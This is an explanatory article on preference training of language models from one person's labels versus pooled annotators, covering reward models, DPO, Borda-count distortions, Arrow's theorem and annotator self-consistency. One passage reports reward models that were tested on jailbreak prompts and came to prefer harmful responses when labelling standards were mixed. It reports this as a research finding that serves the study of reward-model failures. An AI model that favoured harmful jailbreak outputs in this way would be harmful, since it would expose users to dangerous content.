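# Training a language model on one person's preferences

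## What does it mean for one person to supply all the preference data?

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can answer the same request in many different ways. People called annotators compare some of those answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the kind they picked. The annotators are usually a paid workforce, and their comparisons go into one dataset. In single-annotator training, one person makes all the comparisons.

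Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator preferred. Suppose the prompt asks whether to lend a friend $2,000. Response A warns in three sentences that the money may not come back. Response B encourages the loan in a page of text with headings. If the annotator chooses A, the dataset records that choice but not whether the reason was A's length, formatting, advice, or something else.

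Developers rely on comparisons because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Comparisons also lose most of the information about how strongly a person feels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had Anthropic's annotators grade the strength of their preferences, then discarded comparisons with the weakest grade and weighted the rest equally. Under that scheme, a moral objection counts the same as a moderate liking for shorter paragraphs.

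### From clicks to scores

A reward model converts the clicks into scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built one for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They took a language model, removed the final layer that produces next-word predictions, and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Nearly all such models rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores:

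P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of −0.5. The gap is 2, and 1/(1 + e^(−2)) is about 0.88, so the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 88%. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

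Training lowers the average of −log P(chosen response) over all the pairs. If the annotator clicked A, the penalty for this pair is about 0.13. If they clicked B, it is about 2.13, and training changes the two scores much more, moving them toward each other.

The meaning of the 88% depends on who did the labeling. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which the probability describes a whole population and each label is a random draw from it, so 88 people in a hundred prefer A. With a single annotator, the number has to describe either how often that person would pick A if asked repeatedly, or the reward model's uncertainty about someone who never wavers. The formula stays the same but its meaning changes, and evidence for one interpretation does not automatically apply to another. For instance, Bai and colleagues found that predicted probabilities closely matched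 actual choices for models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, but their result is about a group of crowdworkers.

### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotator. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. Its developers subtracted a penalty from each score, β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives response y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before the stage began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point to gain scores that may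 be wrong. When one person supplies all the preference data, much of the training signal is therefore a prediction of what that person would have chosen among responses they never saw.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score r with β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), so the language model acts as its own reward model. DPO and separate reward models are often used together. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained Bradley–Terry reward models, used a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style,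 and then applied reinforcement learning.

### Who normally does the labeling

The two projects that set the pattern in 2022 used far fewer people than the thousands suggested by "crowd," a common name for this workforce. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and chose them partly because their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so they could talk closely with its members. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. When two contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

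Anthropic's pool was more lopsided, with roughly 20 crowdworkers producing about 80% of the data, according to Bai and colleagues. Their datasets contained some 162,000 comparisons, so if that share held throughout, each of the 20 made around 6,500 choices on average. One person can therefore label at a useful scale, as several already have within a pool. The same crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and Anthropic did not filter them for agreement.

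Collecting preference data has since become more professional and harder for outsiders to see. Lambert describes vendors that deliver labels in weekly batches and charge about $500,000 for a smaller contract, and he notes that outsiders do not know how the newest models divide the work between human and AI judges. Humans still make some of the comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, mentions platform workers who help through preference selection. Some labelers are now specialists. Two contractors told Business Insider, in a report relayed by dev.ua, that they earned $280 for a task of about an hour on a project in which software developers tested versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

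A small number of human labels can also help produce a much larger training set. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, began with a small set of preference pairs that human annotators checked under a strict protocol. Language models then labeled more pairs, using the human-labeled ones as examples, and reward models trained on those labels helped filter a much larger pool of public data. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

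Some preference datasets do come from large crowds. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) drew on 3,603 annotators in five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons each, about a hundredth of the estimated number for a busy Anthropic crowdworker. Most published datasets don't come with even this much information about whose preferences they contain. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from language-processing papers and found that the papers often omitted the annotators' training, language proficiency and social background, as well as how much they agreed with each other.

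### Arrangements that resemble one-person training

Strictly speaking, single-annotator training means that one person labeled every pair. Few studies do this, and most of the relevant evidence comes from three other setups that are easily mistaken for it.

A preference dataset can have only one label per pair and still reflect many people's opinions, as InstructGPT's does. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this typical RLHF setup by taking MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and four labels on every pair, and keeping one of the four labels at random. Nie and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by using only one label per pair. Three annotators judged each of a set of pairs from Meta's user traffic. A reward model trained on one randomly drawn label per pair predicted the unanimous judgments with 71.0% accuracy, against 70.9% for a model trained only on pairs where all three had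 agreed and 66.8% for an untrained baseline. One label per pair was therefore enough, at least for judging how engaging a chat reply is. The experiment didn't test whether one person is enough, because the randomly drawn labels came from different people.

A pool with a few dominant annotators, such as Anthropic's early data, comes closer to the single-person case. Heavy contributors can leave a recognizable trace. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), researchers trained a small language model to tell which of a dataset's five most productive annotators had created an example, or whether someone else had. The model was often right, and knowing the annotator also helped a model with the dataset's actual task. But those annotators were writing text, which reveals far more about a person than choosing between two finished responses. In preference data, the heavy contributors'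 choices are also mixed with everyone else's, and they can't be separated after pooled training because it keeps no record of who gave which label.

Training a reward model on one person's labels differs from personalizing one. A personalized reward model learns from many people and then adjusts its scores to a given user, often after a handful of comparisons. Most of what it has learned about human preferences still comes from other people. An individual reward model learns from one person's labels alone. Even if both models predict that person's choices equally well, only the individual model shows what can be learned from those labels on their own.

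### Whose judgment the labels carry

A person who supplies all the preference data may still be applying somebody else's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' views to new cases, annotators who give independent evidence about some fact, and annotators who have the authority to settle how a system should behave. On Coyne's account, that authority depends on a representative group, so a lone annotator does not have it. This objection matters if the model will serve the public, but much less if it will serve only the person who trained it.

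When one person supplies all the preference data, it matters more whether their choices reflect their own values or someone else's instructions. A contractor who faithfully follows a company's rubric passes on the rubric. Ouyang and colleagues regard InstructGPT as aligned partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about hard cases. The annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* were instead told to go by their individual opinions and ignore any outside standard. One-person training can show how a person's values enter a model only if that person is given similar instructions.

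The person also has less control than "all the preference data" suggests, because they usually supply only the labels. The prompts usually come from elsewhere (for InstructGPT, mostly from OpenAI's customers), and a model writes the responses. An annotator who dislikes both answers about the loan can't say what they would have told the friend.

All of this makes it hard to say what a one-person model has learned from its annotator. The click on response A could reflect a value, such as thinking that honesty about risk matters more than encouragement, but it could just as easily reflect a taste for short answers or a habit of picking whichever response comes first. The pretrained model's existing associations also affect how a lesson about loans carries over to a question about medical advice. Their influence is probably large, because a two-way choice carries at most one bit of information,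 so 6,500 of them come to less than a kilobyte. Nearly everything else the finished model does has to come from somewhere other than the annotator.

Much of what an annotator teaches a model is also shared with other annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so most of what they learned was not specific to the labelers who supplied the data. A model trained on one person's preferences could therefore behave sensibly, or please its annotator, even if very little of its behavior comes from that annotator in particular. It is still unclear which parts of such a model come from the person's values, which from taste or habit, and which were already in the pretrained model. To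 find out, researchers would need to compare it with models trained on other people's labels for the same pairs, and test it in situations that the annotator never rated.

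## What does pooling many people average away?

In pooled training, a reward model gives each response a single score to represent the preferences of everyone who labeled the data. This does little harm where annotators agree, but where they disagree, the score can reflect a set of preferences that none of them holds.

Suppose two annotators repeatedly compare a short answer with a long one. Annotator A picks the short answer with probability 0.9, and annotator B with probability 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the short answer wins. A reward model trained on A alone would therefore score the short answer higher by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. One trained on B alone would score it lower by 1.39, because ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If A and B each supply half of a pooled dataset, the short answer wins 55% of the comparisons, and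 the gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. That gap would fit someone nearly indifferent between the answers, although A clearly prefers the short one and B the long one.

The effect on a language model depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty: the tuned model's probability of writing response y is proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β). If the starting model writes the short and the long answer equally often, and never anything else, the three rewards lead to these results:

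| Labels from | Score gap, short minus long | Short answers written at β = 1 | Short answers written at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| B alone | −1.39 | 20% | under 0.01% |
| A and B pooled | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |

At β = 1, each model reproduces the choice frequencies in its training data. With a weaker penalty, a small lead in the pooled data becomes a large lead in the model's output. B, who picks the short answer one time in five, now receives it 88% of the time. As β shrinks toward zero, the pooled model comes to write only the short answer, as a model trained on A alone would.

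Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. The average of A's and B's own gaps is 0.41, about twice the pooled gap, because pooling averages probabilities, and near 0 and 1 even a large change in the gap barely changes the probability. If A picked the short answer 99% of the time, A's own gap would more than double, to 4.60, but the pooled probability would rise by less than five points. With three people, the average gap and the pooled gap can favor different answers. Suppose this surer A labels alongside two people like B. The average of their gaps favors the short answer by 0.61, but the short answer wins only 46% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled reward favors the long one.

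### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, use coffee to illustrate the problem. One annotator loves iced coffee and the other loves hot coffee. On each trial, one of them, chosen at random, compares two cups at random temperatures. The dataset records which cup won, but not which annotator chose it. A model trained on a simulation of this setup learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

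This happens because the hot-coffee drinker settles for lukewarm coffee over iced, and the iced-coffee drinker settles for lukewarm over hot. Lukewarm coffee therefore gets votes against both favorites, and both annotators prefer it to anything scalding.

One person who enjoys both iced and hot coffee would produce very different data, because that person picks either one over lukewarm nearly every time. In the simulation with a single such annotator, the reward model recovered both peaks, so the Bradley–Terry formula can represent someone with two tastes. It fails when the two tastes belong to different people and the data doesn't record who made each choice.

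Dumoulin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with text. They trained two small language models on news sentences, one on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. These models served as simulated annotators, each preferring sentences like those it was trained on. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens, supplied 32,768 pairs of sentences to judge. In one dataset, a coin flip decided which annotator judged each pair. In the other, a single simulated annotator that blended both sets of preferences equally judged every pair. A model tuned on the two-annotator data wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have, while a model tuned on the blended annotator's data wrote both short and long sentences.

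The annotators in these experiments were programs that followed the choice rule the training method assumes, which no human follows exactly. The result is still useful because the two datasets differed only in whether the tastes belonged to one annotator or were split between two. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest recording an identifier for each annotator and giving it to the model as an input. They also tried to separate the two annotators without identifiers, which worked for the coffee, where they specified the number of groups, but failed for the sentences.

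### Pooled training as an election

The coffee drinker's identity is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the available responses, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

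Training stops when small changes to the scores no longer help, which happens when each response's predicted wins, added up over all opponents, match its actual wins. (This needs a small correction if training also discourages large scores.) Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so a response with more actual wins in total must end up with a higher score, regardless of which people preferred it or how much they cared.

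An example from the proofs shows how this can go wrong. I label its three responses X, Y and Z, and divide the population into groups according to how much they value each one:

| Response | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X has by far the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But pooled training ranks Y first, because Y beats Z 90% of the time and those wins count as much as any others. Voting theorists call X a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can miss such winners.

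*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the Borda result to DPO and gives an example closer to everyday use. One third of users strongly favor long summaries, one third strongly favor short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, yet DPO ranks medium first. With the rewards in the example, a medium summary beats either alternative only about 50.3% of the time. That is enough to decide the ranking, and a weak penalty can turn the small margin into a large difference in what the model writes.

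A Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset, even when the data is unlimited. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, using estimated rewards for different groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, including the top answer for 136 of them. Survey options are a limited stand-in for chatbot responses, but the same problem would affect any developer who decides which model outputs to show annotators.

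These theorems describe an idealized case with a fixed list of responses, unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give each response any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that language models don't have a fixed list of candidates, because the possible outputs form a vast, structured space and the model changes as data comes in. So the Borda result is better evidence of the direction of the distortion than of the exact ranking inside any particular chatbot.

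Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if it acts like random noise, drawn independently and from the same distribution for every response, pooled training still generally ranks responses by their average value. Disagreement causes trouble when it is tied to particular kinds of response, such as long ones.

### How much the data must reveal about the annotators

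If the Borda count is the wrong target, the obvious replacement is the average of everyone's rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue that some form of weighted average is the only well-defined target. Predicted choices depend only on the gaps between a person's scores, so the data can't determine where anyone's scale begins. Adding ten points to all of one person's scores could change who counts as least satisfied, and so change the result of a rule such as "maximize the score of the least satisfied person." It wouldn't change how a weighted average ranks responses.

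Anonymous labels aren't enough to determine how much people value a response on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary populations in which everyone values response X at 0. In the first, half the people value Y at 3 and half at −1, so Y is better on average. In the second, half value Y at 1 and half at −3, so Y is worse. If people always choose the response they value more, both populations split evenly between X and Y, and no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves the same impossibility for any preference model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards, including Bradley–Terry.

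Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to help, even if that person is anonymous. A separate model can learn from these pairs how one person's choices are related, which gives an estimate of how much rewards vary between people. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct DPO's predicted probabilities. The correction is approximate because it accounts for the spread of people's rewards but not the full shape of their distribution.

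When every type of user labels every pair, a training loss found by Shirali and colleagues recovers the best model for the average reward as data grows, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For example, A and B both pick the short answer with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and both pick the long one with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The ratio of these is 2.25, and half its logarithm is 0.41, exactly the average of their two gaps. A and B agree on only 26% of the data, so the loss discards the other 74%. The discarded share grows with the number of types. If ten types each picked the same response with probability 0.7, they would all agree less than 3% of the time.

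The researchers expected to find a loss that also used the disagreements, but they proved that none exists when there are more than three types, at least among losses that depend on a pair of responses only through the probabilities that the tuned and starting models give them. The two-person case gives some intuition. The chance that A picks the short response while B picks the long one depends on both the average of their gaps and the distance between them. A loss that tunes one shared model has no separate quantity for that distance, so using the split votes would bias the estimate of the average.

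As an alternative, they recommend learning a separate reward for each type of user, averaging those rewards, and using the average to relabel the data for standard DPO. This uses all the labels but requires training and storing several reward models. With only one type of user, the unanimous-pairs loss becomes the standard DPO loss and discards no pairs. Standard DPO is therefore sound for a single annotator whose choices follow one fixed reward.

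Repeated questions can show how much of the disagreement in a pool lies between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two different annotators disagree on a pair with how often one annotator disagrees with themselves. The difference between the rates isolates lasting disagreement between people. In a large population made up half of people like A and half of people like B, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 49.5% of the time, but one annotator asked twice would switch only 25% of the time. Anonymous single labels would look the same if everyone instead picked the short answer with probability 0.55, but both rates would then be 49.5%.

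A forced choice can also hide people who would rather say "neither," so Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting annotators abstain. In their simulations, a program had to choose whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalize the model, or ask for more information. Its choices stayed near chance with anonymous labels alone and became reliable only with both repeats and abstentions.

### What a single annotator removes

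Using a single annotator removes the need to combine different people's preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the 18th century that combining them by majority vote can produce a cycle. Suppose three people rank a short, a medium and a long answer from best to worst. One ranks them short, medium, long; another ranks them medium, long, short; and the third ranks them long, short, medium. Two of the three prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short, so no answer beats both of the others.

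Arrow's impossibility theorem generalizes the problem. It covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Suppose such a rule must also meet two seemingly modest requirements: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets both. The Borda count is not a dictatorship, but it violates the second requirement, so its results can change with the alternatives in the dataset.

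Single-annotator training avoids Arrow's theorem by accepting the dictatorship. Other people's preferences still exist, but the developer has not collected them.

Pooled training doesn't have to run into Arrow's result either, because the theorem assumes that only the order of each person's preferences is available. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note that preferences can be averaged if their strength can be measured and compared between people. They propose measuring strength by how long an annotator takes to choose, assuming that stronger preferences produce faster decisions. They prove that, under a standard psychological model of decision-making, choices and response times together recover the population's average preference, even if each anonymous person makes just one choice. Their method assumes that everyone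 needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so an annotator who generally decides quickly could appear to have strong preferences. Their test on human data used choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, because standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

### The same mixture inside one head

One person's labels still depend on hidden context, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define to also include the day of the week, momentary errors, and different interpretations of the instructions. An annotator might pick the short answer 90% of the time in the morning, when busy, and 20% of the time in the evening. If half the labels come from each part of the day, the pooled probability is again 0.55 and the gap 0.20, and the reward model again represents a preference that the person doesn't have in the morning or the evening.

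Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that mixing standards of judgment can make a reward model favor harmful responses more often. They used Anthropic's preference data, in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, and had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it under the opposite standard so that the standard couldn't be inferred from the prompt. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of cases, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of cases. Because the experiment mixed standards of judgment, one person who switched between them without recording it could cause the same problem.

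Changes in wording can also shift choices. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) recounts an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which two groups chose between programs to fight an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. The groups' choices differed predictably because the descriptions of the programs differed. Since the experiment compared groups, it shows that framing matters but not how often any one person would switch.

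Dumoulin and colleagues' remedy is to record who gave each label. With a single annotator, the equivalent is to record the session, time and instructions for each label and give them to the reward model. The repeat test also works with sessions in place of people. If the annotator changes their answer to a repeated question more often between sessions than within one, something other than random error has changed. One person can also compare their morning and evening choices and say which they stand by, whereas A and B may never settle their disagreement.

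The hardest case for a single reward is a person whose choices go in circles. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argued from experimental evidence that utility theory fails to describe many individual preferences for this reason. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) used specially constructed gambles and reported that such cycles could be consistent and predictable under particular conditions. One proposed explanation is that people ignore small differences on one dimension until they add up. An annotator might prefer a medium answer to a short one and a long answer to a medium one, because each is more thorough and only slightly longer, but prefer the short answer to the long one because the difference in length is too large to ignore.

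The evidence for stable cycles is disputed. Tversky's main experiment had only eight participants. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), he concluded that at least two of them were intransitive beyond what sampling error could explain. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his statistical analysis, which did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined his data along with more than 20 other studies and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity.

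Changing moods can make one person's preferences look cyclic. If Condorcet's three voters were instead three equally common moods of one person, that person would choose short over medium, medium over long, and long over short, each two-thirds of the time, even though their ranking was consistent at every moment. Any consistent ranking satisfies at most two of those three preferences, so across any mixture of moods the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. If someone made each choice 80% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.4, and changing moods between consistent rankings could not explain their choices.

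A Bradley–Terry reward model treats both people identically. Each of the three answers wins as often as it loses overall, so the model gives them all the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair, even if the annotator's choices are highly predictable.

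## How consistent is one person, and does consistency help?

Preference training assumes that an annotator who picks response A today would pick it again next week. Developers rarely check this. They usually report how often two different annotators agree on the same pair. *TaP* (2025) uses 60% to 75% as its reference range for this agreement, and InstructGPT's contractors fell within it, at 73%.

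How often people agree depends heavily on which pairs they compare. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a set of summary comparisons on which researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one was a human-written reference. Agreement rose to about 95% after the researchers discussed the comparisons.

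These figures combine disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency. When one person supplies every label, only that person's inconsistency remains, so the value of single-annotator training depends partly on how large it is.

### The same person, three days later

Few studies retest people's judgments of chatbot responses, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one response drew on personal memories and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called the response "much better," and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better."

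These people therefore agreed with themselves about as often as strangers agree with each other in other datasets. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, even if the comparisons were all independent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The 24 changed answers may not all be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" on the second visit, which would count as a change. Near-identical responses are not an obvious explanation for the changes, because the researchers had chosen pairs whose responses differed substantially.

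People can be much more consistent when the question is simpler, such as how similar two responses are rather than which one is better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators' similarity ratings stayed highly stable when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order.

### The most a model could get right

Repeat agreement limits how well any model can predict a person's labels. Suppose someone has a usual choice on every pair and departs from it with probability e, independently each time. Two answers to the same pair match if both are the usual choice or both depart from it, so

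repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Setting this to 0.68 gives e = 0.2. A perfect model of the person would always predict their usual choice, so it would match 1 − e, or 80%, of their labels.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Suppose instead that the person always gives the same answer on 36% of the pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, because half of the coin flips would match by chance. But a perfect model would match only 68% of their labels, because it would match all of the consistent ones and half of the rest. Every other way of spreading the errors gives a ceiling between 68% and the ceiling for equally likely errors.

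| Original preference | Repeat agreement | Ceiling if errors are spread evenly | Ceiling if all errors are coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0% | 80% | 68% |
| "Much better" | 73.9% | 85% | 74% |
| "Slightly better" | 58.6% | 71% | 59% |

The Bradley–Terry model implies that a person's inconsistent choices will cluster to some extent on pairs of responses with similar scores. It predicts that a person will split almost evenly between two responses with nearly equal scores, but will depart from their usual choice less than 2% of the time when the scores differ by 4.

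The calculation also fails if people really change their minds. If the ten participants had revised 32% of their preferences during the three days, a model could in principle match every label from the first session but only 68% of those from the second.

The ceiling can be higher than the agreement rate, though researchers sometimes confuse the two. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. But two experts can disagree because either one made an error, whereas a perfect model would disagree with an expert only when the expert was wrong. If the experts shared one set of preferences and erred at a uniform rate, the formula above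 would put the ceiling at 83%.

Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. With e = 0.2, a model that correctly predicts a person's usual choice on 80% of pairs matches 68% of their labels, and one that does so on 90% of pairs matches 74%, so a ten-point improvement is measured as six points.

### Who should get the kidney?

Researchers have run larger repeat tests on moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

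In the larger of their two studies, they analyzed answers from 52 people. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated comparisons with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. The percentages count matches with a person's usual choice, so they are comparable to the ceilings in the table above. An average of 86% means that two answers from the same person would match between 76% and 86% of the time.

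On one contested comparison, 52.9% of all answers favored patient A, but participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Pooling the answers would show almost no preference, even though most participants had a fairly firm one.

On the contested comparisons, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it, so haste does not seem to explain the changed answers. The largest gap was between averages of 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. People also changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores on a formula that the researchers had fitted to that person's choices.

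*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study, which analyzed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers estimated each person's scoring formula from comparisons that did not repeat, and again found that people changed their answers more often on close calls. If people judge chatbot responses in the same way, their errors also cluster on hard pairs, and 80% is too high a ceiling for the memory study.

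Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard pairs are the most informative ones, so a developer who drops them loses useful data. Nearly everyone gives the kidney to a patient who is better off on every relevant measure. A developer can learn more from a choice between a patient with more years to gain and one who has waited longer, because the answer depends on how the person weighs those two factors.

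People whose choices are inconsistent are harder to model. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on each participant's choices and tested it on choices left out of training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both. For the unstable group, models also tended to make more errors when more choices came between the training session and the test.

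Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' attributes as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and respect a considered change of mind, but the choices look the same in both cases.

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's choices are more consistent with their own from other sessions than with other people's. They fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap probably understates the difference, because each same-person model was fitted to one session, while the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so were less noisy.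 Even when the researchers simulated a participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

A person may also waver because they have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when a survey asked them the same political question at different times. Researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers routinely train on non-attitudes as if they were preferences. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale:

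| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Scores one person gave the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a standard greeting in reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt |
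| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 240 of 673 were (35.7%). The median rate across individual annotators was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

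These rates are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 flagged PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical responses. In the others, the scores may have differed because the responses did. The rate also depends on the choice of pairs. A robustness check on a larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs found 54.9% inconsistent.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts for harmfulness, once each, with no repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts among the 150, but judged that four pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of people's paired ratings for them differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in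 the other. However, the average ratings for the two wordings were about 80 and 65, which suggests that many people saw a difference between them.

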